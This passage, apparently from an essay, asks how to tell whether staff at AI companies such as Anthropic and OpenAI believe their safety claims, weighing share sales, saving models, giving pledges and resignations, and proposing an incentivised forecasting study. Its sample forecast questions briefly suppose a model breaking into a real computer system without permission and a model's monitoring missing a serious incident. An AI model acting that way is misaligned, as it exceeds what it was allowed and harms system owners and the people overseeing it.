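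Private forecasts would help too. Before each release, a company could ask its staff for the probability of a serious incident within six months and lodge the answers with an outside body. If staff said 5 per cent and incidents followed a third of releases, they were sincere and overconfident. If staff said 30 per cent while the company told customers that an incident was very unlikely, the company was misleading them.

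Researchers could also survey staff anonymously, with outside AI researchers as the control group, and ask everyone the same questions about catastrophe risk and each company's safeguards. If Anthropic's staff rated Anthropic the safest and OpenAI's staff rated OpenAI the safest, at least one group would be wrong, and the pattern would resemble the valuations in Moore and colleagues' experiment, where buyers' and sellers' agents each favoured their own side. But people who already admired a company's approach to safety may have been more likely to join it, so the survey should include recruits who have accepted a job but not yet started.

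Investigators should also consider who produced the existing documents. Much of the evidence against Anthropic comes from Anthropic itself, through its risk reports, its share offering and the access it gave METR. There would be much less evidence against a developer that published nothing and gave evaluators no access, but that wouldn't mean its safeguards work.

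## Apply the tests to AI developers: what they do with money and careers

The securitization managers' homes were useful evidence because a manager who expected a crash could have protected himself by not buying. Similar evidence about AI developers would have to come from a choice that people who fear a catastrophe would make differently from people who don't. Company shares are nearly useless as evidence of whether someone fears human extinction, even though staff at OpenAI and Anthropic own a great many and have had several chances to sell.

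### Why shares can't reveal a fear of extinction

Suppose a researcher owns shares worth $1 million. She expects them to be worth $1.5 million in five years if the world survives, and she could instead sell them now and keep the cash. If everyone dies, the shares and the cash are equally worthless to her. If p is the probability she gives to extinction, the expected advantage of keeping the shares, in millions of dollars, is

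(1 − p) × 1.5 − (1 − p) × 1.0 = (1 − p) × 0.5.

Her expected gain from keeping the shares is $500,000 if she thinks extinction is impossible and $400,000 if she puts it at 20 per cent, so she should keep them in both cases. If she expected them to fall to $0.8 million, she should sell, whatever she thinks about extinction. Disliking risk doesn't change this, because extinction leaves her in the same position whether she keeps the shares or sells them.

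A housing crash is different because the seller keeps the cash. Take a house worth $1 million that will be worth $1.2 million if there is no crash and $0.6 million if there is one. Ignoring the cost of living elsewhere, keeping it beats selling only when

1.2 × (1 − p) + 0.6 × p > 1, or p < 1/3,

where p is now the probability of a crash. An owner who thinks a crash is more likely than that should sell, so his decision is evidence of what he expects.

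Fear of extinction may even go along with holding shares, because someone who thinks AI will soon become extremely powerful may expect both enormous profits and a serious chance of disaster. Shareholdings are a slightly better test of whether someone fears a catastrophe that leaves survivors, since cash might keep its value longer than shares in the company responsible, but nobody can be confident that cash would buy much either.

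Share sales are better evidence of what insiders believe about smaller accidents. If a model helped criminals shut down a hospital network, lawsuits might halve the developer's share price but leave employees' bank savings intact. An engineer who thought such a failure of the safeguards was likely would have a reason to sell. Share sales are also evidence of whether insiders expect the enormous investment in AI to pay off.

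### Who has sold shares

*AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic sold an estimated $14 billion of shares in the five years to June 2026. By then OpenAI had held at least eight share sales, which brought its employees more than $9 billion. The table adds later sales and some figures from a Chinese news report, 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026).

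| Date | Sellers | Amount | Company's value at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenAI staff | $1.5 billion | Not given |
| May 2025 | Anthropic staff | Not given | $58 billion |
| October 2025 | OpenAI staff | $6.6 billion | $500 billion |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic staff | Less than the $5–6 billion that investors reportedly wanted to buy | $350 billion |
| August 2026 | Current and former OpenAI staff | $7 billion | $852 billion |
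| November 2026 | Anthropic's seven co-founders | $1.96 billion | About $1.5 trillion |

These large sales are hard to interpret without knowing how much stock the sellers kept. The August sale was worth less than 1 per cent of OpenAI. Employees of private companies also have ordinary reasons to sell. Wilson notes that they may owe tax on their shares before they can sell any, and many have most of their wealth in one company.

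Anthropic's staff share sale in early 2026 is mild evidence of commercial optimism. Staff sold fewer shares than buyers wanted, possibly because some thought they would get a better price by waiting until the company listed on the stock market. If so, they were right, at least at first.

The founders' sales attracted more suspicion, but the timing does not support it. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, suggested that they "saw the writing on the wall", though he also wrote that nobody can determine their motives. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, reported that each founder sold about 3.38 million shares, worth roughly $280 million, in the offering itself. The company set the price at $83 on 18 November, before public trading began. The shares closed at $97.17 the next day and fell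 below $83 only the following week. Anthropic had also disclosed in October that existing shareholders would sell.

Each founder sold about 1.4 per cent of his or her shares and kept between 237 and 241 million. Keeping them does not necessarily show confidence, because the founders cannot yet sell most of them. They agreed to a lockup that bars sales for up to a year, although they can sell some shares after about six months. The $280 million is also enough to live on very comfortably if the remaining shares become worthless, just as Richard Fuld's earlier sales of Lehman shares were enough for him when the bank failed.

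Other Anthropic staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading, as Dina (2026) reported in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*. A breakdown of who sold would be useful. If the engineers who run the safeguards sold much more often than salespeople with similar wealth, that might suggest they expect an accident that would hurt the company, though it would not be evidence about extinction.

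### How much a frightened person would save

Saving is a better test than holding shares, because a person benefits from her savings only if she lives to spend them. But even a strong fear of extinction should change saving only a little.

Imagine a life divided into two periods. An employee earns 100 in the first and nothing in the second, her savings earn no interest, and she cares about both periods equally. Assume also that she has log utility, which means that every doubling of her spending adds the same amount of satisfaction. If p is the chance that a catastrophe kills her before the second period, she chooses her spending now, c, to maximise

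ln(c) + (1 − p) × ln(100 − c).

At the best choice, spending one more unit now adds exactly as much satisfaction as she expects from saving it:

1/c = (1 − p)/(100 − c).

Rearranging gives c = 100/(2 − p), so the share of her income that she spends now is 1/(2 − p).

| Chance of catastrophe | Spent now | Saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 5% | 51.3 | 48.7 |
| 10% | 52.6 | 47.4 |
| 20% | 55.6 | 44.4 |
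| 50% | 66.7 | 33.3 |

Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent spends a share of her income that is less than 6 percentage points higher than someone who sees no risk. Even someone who puts it at 50 per cent saves a third of her income, because she would be destitute if she spent everything and survived.

A large survey could detect differences of this size. Suppose individual saving rates typically vary by 20 points around the average. Using the same threshold and chance of success as in the housing calculation, distinguishing a group that fears a 5 per cent risk from one that fears a 20 per cent risk would take about

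2 × 7.84 × 20² / 4.3² ≈ 340 people in each group.

Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. The greater difficulty is that other beliefs affect saving just as much. Suppose the employee in the example sees no risk of catastrophe but expects AI to bring her an income of 11 in the second period. Her total is then 111, and she spends half of it now, or 55.5. A colleague who expects no such income but puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent spends almost the same amount.

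Financial markets raise the same problem on a larger scale. Interest rates reflect the expectations of everyone who borrows and lends, so they provide almost no information about what a few thousand people at AI companies believe. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that people would want to spend more now if they expected AI either to enrich them or to kill them. Real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would then have to rise to attract lenders. In an earlier post, they pointed out that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it.

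Expecting powerful AI could also make someone save more. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy in which AI takes over work and each household controls a share of the AI that depends on its wealth when the AI arrives. An employee who expects this has a reason to save now, even if she also thinks AI might kill her. Others may plan only for the future in which they survive, because they think their financial choices won't matter if they die.

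There seem to be no public figures on how much AI staff save, or on whether they put off having children, pay into pensions or start long courses of training. Anecdotes would be hard to interpret, because an engineer with no pension may fear extinction, expect AI to make pensions unnecessary, or just be rich enough not to need one. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an estimate that the listing left as many as 2,800 employees with holdings of more than $10 million each.

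### Promises to give the money away

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares in the company. The pledges were worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). About half of staff also take part in a donation programme, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites an estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion of shares.

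Someone who doubts she will live to old age gives up less by pledging her fortune, so fear of catastrophe could make people more generous. But very rich people can give away most of their money without much sacrifice, whatever they expect to happen. A founder with $20 billion would still have $4 billion after giving away 80 per cent. The founders would also keep their influence. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) explains that a founder could give away 98 per cent of his stake and still help decide how the founders' controlling vote is cast.

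Dario Amodei gave a different reason for the pledge. In a January 2026 essay, he argued that people who become rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic effects, and warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". This worry is mainly about AI making a few people extremely rich, so even someone who thought extinction very unlikely could reasonably share it. The pledge is also good publicity, and it isn't binding. In its filing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

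The employees have an extra incentive to give. Anthropic adds three shares for every share that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for every share that newer employees pledge. A longer-serving employee who pledges $1 million of shares directs $4 million to charity. Anyone who cares about a cause and already has enough money might accept that offer.

How quickly people give may be better evidence of what they believe than how much they promise. A donor who thinks the world may end within a few years has little reason to leave money in a charitable fund, and may prefer to spend it on reducing the danger. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that the sense of "extreme peril" around AI should make these donors act more urgently than earlier ones. Because of the lockup, many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so it is too early to judge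 them by how quickly they give.

After that, researchers could compare Anthropic's donors with people at SpaceX who became rich when it listed in June 2026. SpaceX also develops AI, so the fairest comparison would be with those who work on its rockets. Even then, someone who donates quickly may simply want to help poor people now or reduce this year's tax bill.

Giving shares away can also weaken the reward for optimism. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, their spokesperson told the New York Times. If Moskovitz praises Anthropic's safeguards, personal profit is therefore a less likely motive, although he may still want to have backed a good company.

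### What a resignation can show

Stockton Rush could have avoided the risk of diving in Titan by staying on the surface, but a researcher who leaves an AI company such as Anthropic still faces almost exactly the same risk of extinction. Staying in the job is therefore poor evidence that she thinks AI is safe, because she may be terrified and believe that her work helps. Resigning is mostly evidence of whether she thinks the company is making things better or worse, and of what she is willing to be part of.

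Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before his shares would have vested, is good evidence that he was sincere. He apparently cared about leaving at once or about not taking the money, because fear of extinction alone wouldn't have made him leave before the shares vested. Even if he thought AI had a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone by 2030, the shares would have kept about half their expected value to him, and he could have collected them by waiting two months. How large a sacrifice he made depends on what the shares were worth and what else he owned.

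When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, having lost confidence that it would act responsibly, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected to lose vested shares that he estimated at about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back departing employees' vested shares. His refusal is strong evidence that he wanted to be able to speak freely and that he meant what he said about the company, but it doesn't show what his former colleagues believed.

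People also resign because they are exhausted, dislike a manager or have a better offer, and they may cite safety because it sounds more admirable. A public resignation can also bring attention that helps someone who wants to campaign or write. Coxon and Kokotajlo gave up or risked something valuable, so these explanations are less convincing for them than for someone who left with all his shares and a new job.

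A handful of resignations would be weak evidence about a whole company. If 10 per cent of Anthropic's 5,300 employees left in an ordinary year, that would be 530 people, and five who cited safety concerns would be less than 1 per cent of them. If the most worried people leave first, a survey of the remaining staff will also find more optimism even if nobody has changed their mind. The securitization conference list had the same weakness.

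### A study that could measure private belief

Since neither shares nor careers reveal much about catastrophe risk, researchers would do better to ask insiders directly and give them a reason to answer accurately. They can't do this for extinction itself, because nobody would be left to collect the prize for predicting it. But they can ask about smaller events that would happen within a year or two, such as these:

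- Will an outside evaluator report by December 2028 that this company's monitoring missed a serious incident?
- Will the company withdraw or restrict a model for safety reasons within six months of releasing it?
- Will one of its models break into a real computer system without permission, according to the system's owner?

Staff would give a probability for each event. As in the debating experiment, the more accurate their answers, the better their chance of winning a prize. A few hundred dollars might not interest people with millions in shares, but a $10,000 donation to a charity of the winner's choice might, since many Anthropic employees already take part in the company's donation programme. A university should hold the answers and show the companies only averages for groups large enough to keep individuals anonymous.

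AI researchers at universities and nonprofits would be the control group. As with the hypothetical mortgage desk, the study should question recruits before they start work and again a year later, and keep following those who leave.

Accuracy then helps separate learning from bias. A recruit may become more optimistic because she has seen safeguards that outsiders don't know about, in which case her forecasts should improve. If they get worse, the job has probably misled her. The table shows how to read some possible results if the list has 100 events and 30 of them happen.

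| Average forecast | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Staff 30%, outsiders 20% | Staff know more than outsiders and are not deceiving themselves |
| Staff 15%, outsiders 28% | Staff are sincere but too optimistic |
| Recruits 15% before they start and 15% a year later | The company attracts optimists, or hires them |
| Recruits 28% before they start and 15% a year later, outsiders unchanged | The job made them less accurate, through its rewards, its culture or bad internal information |
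| Commercial staff 15%, research staff 22%, safety staff 30% | Optimism goes with the role, but only the earlier answers can show whether the role caused it |
| Safety staff 45%, everyone else 30% | Safety staff exaggerate the danger, perhaps because looking for it is their job |

None of these results would settle what insiders think about extinction. Researchers could add an unpaid question about it and see whether the people who best predicted the smaller incidents were more or less worried than the rest. Their accuracy would be a reason to give their views somewhat more weight, but predicting security failures well over two years doesn't make someone a good judge of whether humanity will survive the century.

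The study could easily have too few questions, even with thousands of participants. Suppose staff gave 20 events an average probability of 15 per cent and six happened, twice as many as they expected. If the true probability of each event had been 15 per cent, six or more would still happen about 7 per cent of the time. If 30 out of 100 events happened, luck would be a very poor explanation, provided the events were independent. They might not be, because one faulty model that several companies copied could cause a dozen incidents at once.

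A company could also distort the results by concealing its failures, which would make its most optimistic employees look like the best forecasters. The researchers should therefore use questions that can be settled, as far as possible, by reports from courts, customers and outside evaluators. They should also exclude staff from questions whose outcomes those staff can influence, such as whether the company will withdraw a model.

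Participation may be the hardest problem. The study would overstate worry at the company if only worried employees took part, and understate it if worried employees feared that a manager might identify them. Inviting a random sample and reporting how many refused would help but not remove the problem.

The companies might refuse to cooperate, which would be slight evidence of wilful blindness, like a car dealer's refusal of a free inspection. But a company can have honest reasons to refuse, especially if it is publicly traded, because its employees' forecasts could move the share price. Researchers could meet that objection by leaving out questions about revenue and publishing only after the outcomes are known. A company would then find it harder to explain a refusal.
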